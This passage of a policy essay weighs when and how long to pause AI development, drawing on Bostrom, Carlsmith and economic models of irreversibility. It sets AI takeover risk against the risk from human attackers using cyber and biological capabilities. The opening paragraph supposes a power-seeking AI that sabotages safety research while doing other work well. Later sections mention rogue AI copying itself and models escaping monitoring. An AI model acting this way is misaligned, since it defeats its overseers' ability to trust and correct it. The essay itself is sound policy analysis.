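AI might also become able to disempower humanity before it is much use for safety work, or it might become useful first but advance so fast that there is almost no time before it can disempower humanity. Even with enough time, people might fail to get honest, high-quality work from the systems. A power-seeking AI would have a motive to do safety research badly while doing other work well, and weak checks on the results would make this sabotage easier.

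In a later essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, says he thinks a slowdown of at least a few years would be worthwhile if coordination were ideal. He puts the background risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year, so a delay is worthwhile if each year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhat more than that. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for years, though perhaps not for decades.

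Even by Bostrom's standard, Carlsmith would wait longer. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Bostrom's figure is 2.5 percent because he spreads 40 years of remaining life evenly, but most people alive are young and will die much later. For a pause of a few years, the lower figure is a better guide to how many people would die waiting. If transition risk shrinks by 10 percent a year, using it lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

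Carlsmith sees good reasons to hold AI at a fairly high level of capability, but he also recognizes that the background risk may change. AI could put biological weapons within reach of more people faster than defenses improve, and he calls this an argument for pausing earlier.

### When the safest level for one danger is dangerous for the other

The sweet spot and the offense-favored window may not coincide, because the first depends on what AI systems could do to humanity by themselves and the second on what people can do to each other with AI.

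| How the ranges line up | Where developers could stop | The main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| The sweet spot begins before the window | Inside the sweet spot, before the window opens | The window still lies ahead |
| The sweet spot continues past the window | Beyond the window, before AI could take over | Attacks during the crossing |
| The whole sweet spot lies inside the window | Nowhere that is safe from both | Attackers if they stop, AI itself if they continue |
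| There is no sweet spot | Before AI could take over | People must do most of the safety work themselves |

A single system can belong in different rows for different kinds of attack. Cyberattacks probably belong in the second or third row, since that window seems to have opened by late 2026. Biological attacks may belong in the first, if current or slightly better models can do a lot of useful safety research but can't yet guide someone to a pandemic weapon. A developer that held capability at that level would then prolong the danger from hackers while holding off a worse danger from biological weapons.

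The real conflict is in the third row. Suppose software defenders need an AI that can rewrite whole operating systems without flaws, and an AI that capable could also take over. Pausing below that level would leave attackers with their advantage, while continuing would expose everyone to the risk of a takeover. Better defenses for existing software wouldn't resolve this conflict if they also depended on that AI.

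The conflict is milder if the missing defenses mostly need time rather than better AI. The window may then close without further AI progress, so developers wouldn't have to pass through the rest of it to reach safety. Unlike a late pause, a pause inside the sweet spot would begin before defenses had matured and last until they had. It would work only if people funded the defenses and attackers didn't improve faster than the defenses did.

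Some of the same work protects against both dangers. Carlsmith wants AI to help secure the world's software, partly through formal verification, because a rogue AI would have to break into computers to copy itself or gain resources. He also suggests cheap, rapid diagnostic tests, better disease surveillance, faster vaccine development and far-UVC (ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms), so that a rogue AI couldn't use a pathogen against humanity. All of these would stop human attackers too. They would widen the sweet spot by raising the capability level at which AI could take over, and they would make the window less dangerous.

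Whether an AI could take over depends on the frontier system, but most attackers use models several months older, which gives developers a little more room to pause. A frontier developer could keep a new system in-house for Bostrom's 3.6-month period of fastest progress before most attackers had anything like it. That period is shorter than the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured between open-weight and closed models in mid-2026. A pause of several years would outlast this lag, so attackers would catch up with the level of capability at which the pause began.

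### Who accepts the gamble

Bostrom's advice to hurry toward AGI depends on his decision to count only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this shocking because Bostrom did so much to draw attention to the far future. He also objects that Bostrom measures well-being and largely ignores what people want. Many people care about their descendants or about humanity's survival, and Haggstrom doubts that most would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

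Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never discusses consent. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. He fears that politicians and AI executives will use the paper to justify racing ahead, while Bostrom can always reply that he was only exploring one moral view.

Bostrom did make roughly that reply when Jan Kulveit raised similar objections in the comments on the paper. He wrote, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance", but said it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying by itself. He also warns in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy. But its abstract and conclusion present the surgery comparison without that limit, so Haggstrom's worry about how people will use it seems fair.

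The result depends heavily on the moral assumption. Another commenter reran Bostrom's simpler model, which has no burst of safety progress, for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent initial risk that falls at 10 percent a year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and those people would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

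These objections weaken the case for hurrying more than the case for pausing near the end. Safety researchers may learn fastest once they have the real system, and whether future people count doesn't affect that. Counting future people mostly lengthens the pause, which makes it more important that defenders have caught up with attackers before it starts.

### Whether anyone could stop that late

A late pause would require developers to stop when AI is most useful and most profitable. By then, AI may also have begun to do the research that improves it. At the daily pace of advances that Hammond expects from fully automated research, a sweet spot equal to a year of recent progress would last two to four days, hardly enough time for developers to notice it, let alone negotiate with a rival.

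Carlsmith says that people who plan to race ahead and stop at the last moment should expect skepticism, because racing builds momentum and nobody can be sure that they will be able to stop. He also notes that it may be hard to tell when AI has entered the sweet spot.

Competition also limits how long a pause can last. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. At the rates he assumes, a four-month lead would cover the fastest part of the burst but little of the slower year that follows. Pausing through that year too would require an agreement with the second-place developer.

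Such an agreement may be less hopeless than it sounds. In Carlsmith's two-country example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other country does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. You would want to hurry if you expected the other side to hurry, but you could easily prefer to go slowly if you expected it to wait, because hurrying would add 40 percentage points of risk. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, each side wants to keep building whatever the other does. Carlsmith's result holds only if both governments believe figures something like these, and a government that sees no danger in AI would race anyway.

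Carlsmith thinks a broad coalition that controlled AI chips could be fairly confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years. Better algorithms make a longer pause difficult. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. A five-year late pause would therefore be hard to enforce even if it looked best in theory, though research might slow during a pause, which would lengthen these times.

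The companies' brief stops during 2026 are modest evidence that developers can halt training quickly when frightened, but people were still directing the research then. A more reliable plan would set the stopping point at a stage before AI does most of the research. Carlsmith prefers a series of checks to one large pause. Developers would have to show that each new level of capability is safe enough before moving to it. That would give governments practice in saying no while the stakes were lower, and one missed signal would matter less.

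### Measuring maturity

A pause that lasts until defenses have matured requires a test for when they have, and nobody has agreed on one. Bostrom says that allowing AGI once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than banning it, but that governments may struggle to define those standards precisely. Standards for society's defenses would be at least as hard to write, because so many organizations would have to meet them.

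Such a test does have one practical advantage, which is that inspectors would not need to see an AI developer's secrets to check how fast hospitals install security fixes. Carlsmith worries that international inspectors who judge whether an AI system is safe would need to see its developer's most valuable secrets, which the United States and China would not want to share with each other.

The most useful measures compare defenders' speed with that of the threat. A three-month fix is fast enough if attackers need six months to find the same flaw, but far too slow if they need a week. Carlsmith's list of defenses and the record of 2026 suggest these measures.

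| What to measure | Most recent evidence | A sign of maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the discovery of a flaw to a working fix on nearly every machine | Three to five months inside a company, by Tuskira's estimate | Less time than attackers need to get a model that finds the flaw |
| Time from a published fix to an installed one | Often two to six weeks of testing for ordinary software | Less time than attackers need to turn the fix into an attack |
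| Backlog of known flaws | More than 98 percent of Project Glasswing's findings unfixed after nearly five months | A backlog that keeps shrinking as models improve |
| Attacks on a defended test network | AISI's hardest range fell to two models, with no security staff watching | New models fail when defenders have used them first |
| Time to a vaccine at scale | About 11 months from design to US authorization for Moderna, and longer for most of the world | Doses reach most people before the disease does |
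| Protection that works against any airborne disease | Few buildings have it | Clean air in most shared buildings and good respirators in most homes |

By all these measures, defenses were immature in late 2026. The vaccine measure may be out of reach, because the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic in March 2020, nine months before regulators authorized Moderna's vaccine. Clean air and respirators are a more realistic goal, since they can be in place before an outbreak starts.

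The slowest important organizations are a better guide to whether defenses have matured than the average. If a thousand companies patch within a day and the local water utility takes a year, the average looks excellent but the water supply is still exposed. Governments also need to repeat the measurements with each new generation of models, since a better tool can find more flaws after defenders thought they had found them all, as happened with FFmpeg.

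Deciding how strict the test should be is harder for a late pause than for an early halt. Carlsmith warns against lifting a pause only after something like a formal proof of safety, because people remain exposed to other dangers while they wait. With a late pause, a very strict test instead delays the pause itself, because developers keep building stronger AI until defenses pass. If defenses never pass, developers never stop. In biology, the dangerous period may never end, so a promise to pause once defenses have matured could amount to a promise not to pause at all.

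A workable rule therefore needs a second trigger. Developers would pause when defenses had matured or when AI came close to being able to take over, whichever happened first. If the second trigger came first, the pause would begin while attackers still had the advantage, and they would keep it for as long as the pause lasted. Governments would then have good reason to keep the pause short unless defenses were improving quickly. That possibility also gives them good reason to pay for the air filters and replacement machines years in advance.

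## How should uncertainty about the curve change the choice?

Each of the three options suits some shapes of the curve and fails badly on others, and a government has to choose before it knows the shape. It can still work out which option each unknown favors, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much it would help to learn more before choosing.

### What each unknown favors

Anyone who plans to pause but is unsure when the window opens should pause earlier than their best guess. In the worked example, a year of pause before the window adds 0.1 percent of risk from other dangers, while a year at the peak adds 2 percent, so a planner who could be wrong by a year in either direction does better to aim early. This advice doesn't help if the window has already opened, as it probably has for cyberattacks.

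A choice made in advance depends almost entirely on the average height of the danger, so uncertainty around that average matters little. Exposure known to be 3 points gives a 97.04 percent chance of survival, while even odds of 1 or 5 points give 97.06 percent. A higher average favors an early halt if the halt lasts until defenses have lowered the peak, but it favors speed if the halt only postpones the same window.

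A wider window also means longer exposure to risk, so moving through it faster helps more. If the risk peaks at 2 percent a year, a five-year late pause gives a better chance of success than doubling the speed, unless the window would last more than about seven and a half years at the normal pace. But a wider window also leaves more time for an accident to interrupt the passage through it.

Uncertainty about whether the danger will eventually fall is harder to average out. If it never falls, a late pause that waits for mature defenses never begins, and a fast crossing only brings a permanent danger forward. Of the three options, only an early halt avoids this. A permanent danger also changes the advice for a world already inside the window. A long stop there is normally the worst outcome, but if the danger will never fall, further development only raises the level at which it settles.

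### A table of bets

The next table gives the total chance of catastrophe, in percent, for three possible curves. The figures are invented.

| Option | Narrow window | Wide window | No far side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early halt | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast crossing | 3 | 12 | 40 |
| Late pause | 2 | 14 | 45 |

The early halt carries the same 5 percent risk in every column because the world never enters the window. That is roughly the total risk from other dangers over 50 years at 0.1 percent a year. If the window is narrow, a late pause is safest, because crossing the window adds little risk and safety researchers then get a long, quiet period. If the window never ends, both options that enter it do very badly.

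The best choice depends on the odds of each curve.

| Odds of narrow, wide and no far side | Early halt | Fast crossing | Late pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20 and 10 percent | 5 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| 90, 8 and 2 percent | 5 | 4.46 | 3.82 |

The ranking reverses between the two rows, although a narrow window is by far the most likely case in both. In the first row, more than half of the late pause's risk comes from the 10 percent chance that there is no far side. If the chance of a wide window stays at 8 percent, an early halt is the best choice when the chance of no far side exceeds about 4.7 percent. Well-informed people could easily disagree about whether that chance is 2 percent or 10 percent, and no evidence available in 2026 would settle it.

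If halting is impossible, a fast crossing is slightly better under the first odds, and a late pause is better under the second. With these figures, a fast crossing is not the best of the three options at any odds, so it is only a fallback for people who can't halt.

The 5 percent risk assigned to the halt is also a guess. At the first odds, the halt would still be the best option if leaks or a bad ending raised its risk to as much as 8.5 percent. At the second, it would be the best option only if its risk were below 3.82 percent.

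Some people distrust odds they can't justify and prefer to minimize their largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between the risk they took and the lowest risk they could have taken had they known the truth. The largest regret in the table is 3 points for the early halt, 35 for the fast crossing and 40 for the late pause, so the early halt is the best choice under this rule by a wide margin.

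A forum essay, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, applies the same rule to rival states and reaches the opposite conclusion. Its worst case is that one side pauses while the other secretly continues, reaches superintelligence first and dominates everyone else. The penalty for being caught cheating looks small by comparison. In the table, the halt would lose under this rule only if secret cheating made it more than 35 points worse than the best alternative.

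A commenter replies that a cheater who builds an AI nobody can control loses along with everyone else, and that a pause can reduce this danger over time. The essayist answers that people would not agree on whether safety was improving. The rule can't resolve this dispute, because its result depends entirely on which worst cases are listed.

### What it is worth to find out

Suppose a government could discover the true curve before choosing, but doing so added 1 percentage point of risk. It would choose a late pause if the window turned out to be narrow and an early halt otherwise. The expected risk, including the added point, would be 3.9 percent at the first odds and 3.3 percent at the second. Both figures are lower than for any choice made without knowing the curve.

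But the discovery has to be reliable. Suppose instead that a test shows only whether the window is narrow, and is equally accurate whether it is or not. At these odds, the test has to be right 86 to 88 percent of the time to lower the risk by 1 point. At 80 percent accuracy and the first odds, a government that relied on it would face a risk of about 5.5 percent, higher than if it had halted.

The government must also still be able to act on what it learns. The next table shows the expected risk once the government knows the true curve, leaving out what it takes to learn the curve.

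| Options still open after learning | 70, 20 and 10 percent | 90, 8 and 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| No late pause | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| No early halt | 7.8 | 3.6 |

A government that can no longer halt development gains little from learning more about the curve, because it can do little with what it learns. At the first odds, perfect knowledge would lower its risk only from 8.5 to 7.8 percent, and this 0.7-point drop is smaller than the 1 point of risk it accepted in exchange. Even someone who hopes never to halt development therefore has a reason to build the means to do so, such as chip monitoring and an agreed procedure for inspections.

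### Learning without entering the window

People who draw down a natural reserve face a similar problem if the reserve will collapse below some unknown level. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) models this problem. While the reserve is above its lowest past level, its manager runs no immediate risk of crossing the tipping point but learns nothing more about where it is. The manager learns more only when the reserve falls to a new low, which could also trigger the collapse.

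AI capability presents the same problem in the other direction, since people can learn for certain what more capability does only by building a more capable system. But most attackers get a new capability months after frontier developers do, so people can still learn during a pause whether they have already gone too far.

This suggests increasing capability in steps, with each step lasting longer than the lag before most attackers get comparable models. In mid-2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by about four to seven months. A developer that released a much stronger model every three months would release the second before most attackers had a model as capable as the first, so evidence about the first would come too late to affect the second.

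Before attackers have a capability, defenders with early access can learn how many flaws a model exposes and how quickly people can fix them. They can also test on a small scale whether the curve has a far side. They could run the best available model on one important program until it finds no more flaws, then see what the next model finds. If each new model found fewer serious flaws, that would be evidence of a far side for that program.

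The nearest thing to such a test so far is not encouraging. GPT-6 Cyber found new flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to clean it up. But this is only one program and two models, and Mozilla may not have found every flaw that Mythos Preview could find.

Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with an engineered pathogen, but researchers could measure how much clean air in schools and offices reduces colds and flu. They would learn something about the defenses, which are half of the problem, without creating the pathogen.

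### Waiting before an irreversible step

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to hold back from an irreversible step.

Suppose a dam would be worth 20 to a country, and the valley it would flood is worth either nothing or 36 if left alone, with equal odds. A survey will reveal the valley's value next year, but waiting a year reduces the value of the dam by 1. Building now gives the country 20, and never building gives it 18 on average. If the country waits for the survey, it keeps a valley worth 36 half the time and builds a dam worth 19 the other half, for an average of 27.5. Waiting is better even for a country that doesn't mind risk, because it lets the country learn the valley's value before deciding whether to flood it, which can't be undone. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

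Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Put simply, a sector should adopt the technology when:

gain now > μ × λ × η × L

μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is. η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the total loss if it couldn't. Every year without a disaster lowers μ, so adoption should start with the least dangerous sectors and spread as people grow more confident.

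In their example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year. μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. A more powerful technology should spread more slowly in this case because the damage it can do grows with its capability, while a short delay gives up little of its long-run benefit.

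Although the model is about using a technology and a pause is about creating one, the same reasoning applies to capabilities that will spread once they exist. The model's durations apply less well, because they depend on rough guesses about the damage and assume that people can still respond after the disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that a year without a disaster is equally reassuring whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, and they leave experiments for later work.

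### Harms that appear only in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. Its model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a hidden harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so there is no chance of discovering it then without adoption.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and has a 35 percent chance of being harmful. On average it produces a small loss, so nobody should use it unless they can learn from using it. Suppose also that people value the second period at 90 percent of the first. If they can abandon the technology once they discover the harm, adopting it everywhere at once is worth about 0.54 by Gans's equations, because finding out whether it is harmful is worth much more later than the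 small expected loss now. If they can't abandon it, full adoption produces a loss, but letting a little under half of the economy use it still gains about 0.09.

Gans compares learning through use with "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms without releasing the technology. He calls a planner optimistic if the technology looks worthwhile before anyone learns more, and pessimistic if it doesn't.

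| How people learn | If they can undo adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, sometimes faster if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

So learning favors delay mainly when people can learn without using the technology and can't undo its use. For attacks, the case for delay depends largely on how much people can learn in a laboratory. Gans thinks lab learning works well for products such as drugs, which behave similarly in tests and in ordinary use. It is less reliable when the outcome depends on how people change their behavior. Criminals adapt, so tests on a simulated network can show what a model can do but not how many gangs will use it or which hospitals they will choose.

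His argument is strongest for cyberattacks, because attacks are frequent and most victims survive to learn from them. It also favors models that run on the developer's own computers, since the developer can withdraw them. Releasing a model's weights is much closer to his irreversible case, and a developer can't restrict released weights to just under half of the economy.

Gans's argument gives little support to learning about AI's bioweapon risks through use. He is writing mainly about harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyber threats. His model also always has a second period in which to apply the lesson, and there might not be one after an engineered pandemic.

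### Which choice is irreversible?

The irreversibility effect seems to favor an early halt, because developers can resume training later but nobody can recall a capability that has spread. But the capability may not spread until well after training, so the effect is most directly a reason against release. It is a reason against training only to the extent that theft, rivals or commercial pressure make release likely to follow.

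A pause can also be hard to repeat or undo. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, including a false alarm that discourages later pauses and a moratorium that becomes permanent.

He describes two ways a ban could last without anyone intending it to. Officials might procrastinate, always preferring to launch superintelligence next year, like a swimmer who plans to get into cold water and then hesitates at the edge. Even if they don't procrastinate, those in charge might always be healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades, and their successors would be in the same position when those decades are over.

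If a pause can be used only once, the irreversibility effect is also a reason not to use it yet. In the table of options still open, losing the chance of a late pause adds 0.7 points of risk at the first odds, while losing the chance of an early halt adds 4.9. At the second odds, the increases are 0.9 and about 1.3. These figures favor protecting the ability to halt early, though not necessarily halting now. The difference between the two losses nearly disappears for someone who is confident that the window is narrow.

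### Tests instead of a date

In a model by Bostrom, a developer has a system ready to launch but doesn't know how dangerous it is. The chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe is initially 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the developer considers each value equally likely. Safety work lowers the true figure over time. Whenever it has fallen by another fifth, the developer tests the system, and the chance of failing the test equals the remaining risk. After each result, the developer revises its estimate and either launches or keeps working.

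The average of the seven starting levels is 50 percent, and safety work lowers it to 40 percent by the first test. A pass then lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent, according to Bayes's rule, which combines earlier odds with new evidence. After a second round of safety work, the estimate would be 13 percent with two passes and 56 percent with two failures.

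A system that has passed twice can therefore still be very dangerous. Bostrom says such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk but are better at identifying systems that are clearly terrible.

Even these crude tests improve on a fixed launch date, because the developer can launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. In theory, if gathering evidence has no downside, the best rule for using it can never do worse than the best fixed date, since one possible rule is to ignore the evidence and launch on that date. Bostrom adds the condition that whoever makes the decision must be willing and able to act on the results.

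His tests concern the danger from the AI itself, but the same approach could apply to attackers if governments also tested society's defenses. That would be harder, because a government would have to combine measurements from software makers, hospitals and utilities, some of which might hide bad results.

Other work also favors adjusting the pace as evidence comes in. According to Gan, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo found in 2026 that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers.

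### A rule for each kind of danger

A rule that depends on evidence has to specify that evidence in advance, as the sketch below does for the two kinds of attack and for loss of control over AI.

| Danger | Stop when | Resume when | Speed up when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Defenders with early access can't fix serious flaws before attackers get a similar model | Fixes arrive in time for two generations of models, or the pause has stopped reducing the danger | Most remaining flaws need a stronger model, and defenders will get it first |
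| Biological attacks | A model measurably helps novices in the laboratory, or a training run would exceed a preset limit | Clean air and respirators protect most people against an unfamiliar disease | Only narrow tools, such as those for vaccine design, would benefit |
| Loss of control | A model comes close to being able to take over, or developers can no longer monitor it | The system passes repeated tests, with more safety work between them | Never for this reason |

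Under this rule, cyberattacks had probably met the condition for a stop by late 2026, when most of Project Glasswing's findings were still unfixed and attackers were only months behind the frontier. A stop would begin inside the window, so it should continue only while it is working. In the worked example, the five-year pause at the peak was working if defenses cut the danger by at least 28 to 40 percent a year. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so governments would have to judge it from evidence such as the share of serious flaws fixed and the number of successful attacks on essential services.

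The biological trigger has to be set more cautiously because waiting for an attack would defeat its purpose. A laboratory trial with novices helps somewhat, but it takes months and a stronger model may arrive before the results do, so the table adds a preset limit on training. This limit will sometimes stop a harmless model. The argument for accepting such mistakes is that failing to stop a dangerous model could do irreversible harm.

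The three rows can conflict, because one general model may improve hacking, biology and the ability to escape control at once. A government could first try to separate the dangers by limiting who gets the model or which biological data goes into it. If this doesn't work, the government has to make one decision for all three, weighing the danger that a pause would prevent against the one it would prolong.

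The rule should also specify how to resume development. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a developer that would have used half its computing power to advance the frontier can restart a year late and follow the same path at the same speed with one-eighth. It could put the rest into safety research. Capping the share spent on advancing the frontier would therefore avoid a sudden jump without slowing development below its old pace.

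### How such a rule could fail

The evidence may come too late, as it did with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A trigger based on finished models has the same weakness, so it needs a margin that covers the next model as well as the current one. Developers might also rush a training run to finish before a trigger took effect, or avoid tests they expected to fail.

Regulators may be unable to observe what the rule depends on. Gan compares six pacing rules by what each requires a regulator to see. A complete stop to AI research is the easiest to enforce, because inspectors need to check only that no computing power goes into training or improving models, but it does not depend on how dangerous the models are. A limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe responds most directly to danger. It is also the hardest to enforce, because outside assessors have to estimate the risk itself, which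 nobody knows how to do precisely.

Two promises in the same rule may also conflict. A government might promise to keep monthly risk below a limit and also to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't take the lead. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without better safety knowledge. Even with every chip working on safety, closing that gap would take 17.2 months at the estimated rate of progress, and the government has promised to finish within 30. The government can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as estimated. It won't know how productive the research will be when it writes the rule, so the rule has to state which promise takes priority.

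Rivals make that choice harder. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that secret work toward superintelligence can look exactly like ordinary safety research until it succeeds. Inspectors who count chips and data centers could still limit the scale of cheating, as the commenter suggests, but the essay's author doubts that a given amount of computing power will always produce the same capability. PauseAI acknowledges that less careful companies could catch up during a pause. It argues that this matters less if the pause ends when a condition is met instead of on a set date, because those companies would also have to show that their AI was safe. But the condition protects people only if it binds every company, including those in countries that did not want the pause.

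Finally, a rule can fail when it is time to resume development, because officials who are blamed for a disaster but not for a delay will tend to keep waiting. One remedy is for each pause to expire after a set period unless governments vote to renew it, but each vote also gives countries that want to leave the agreement a chance to do so.
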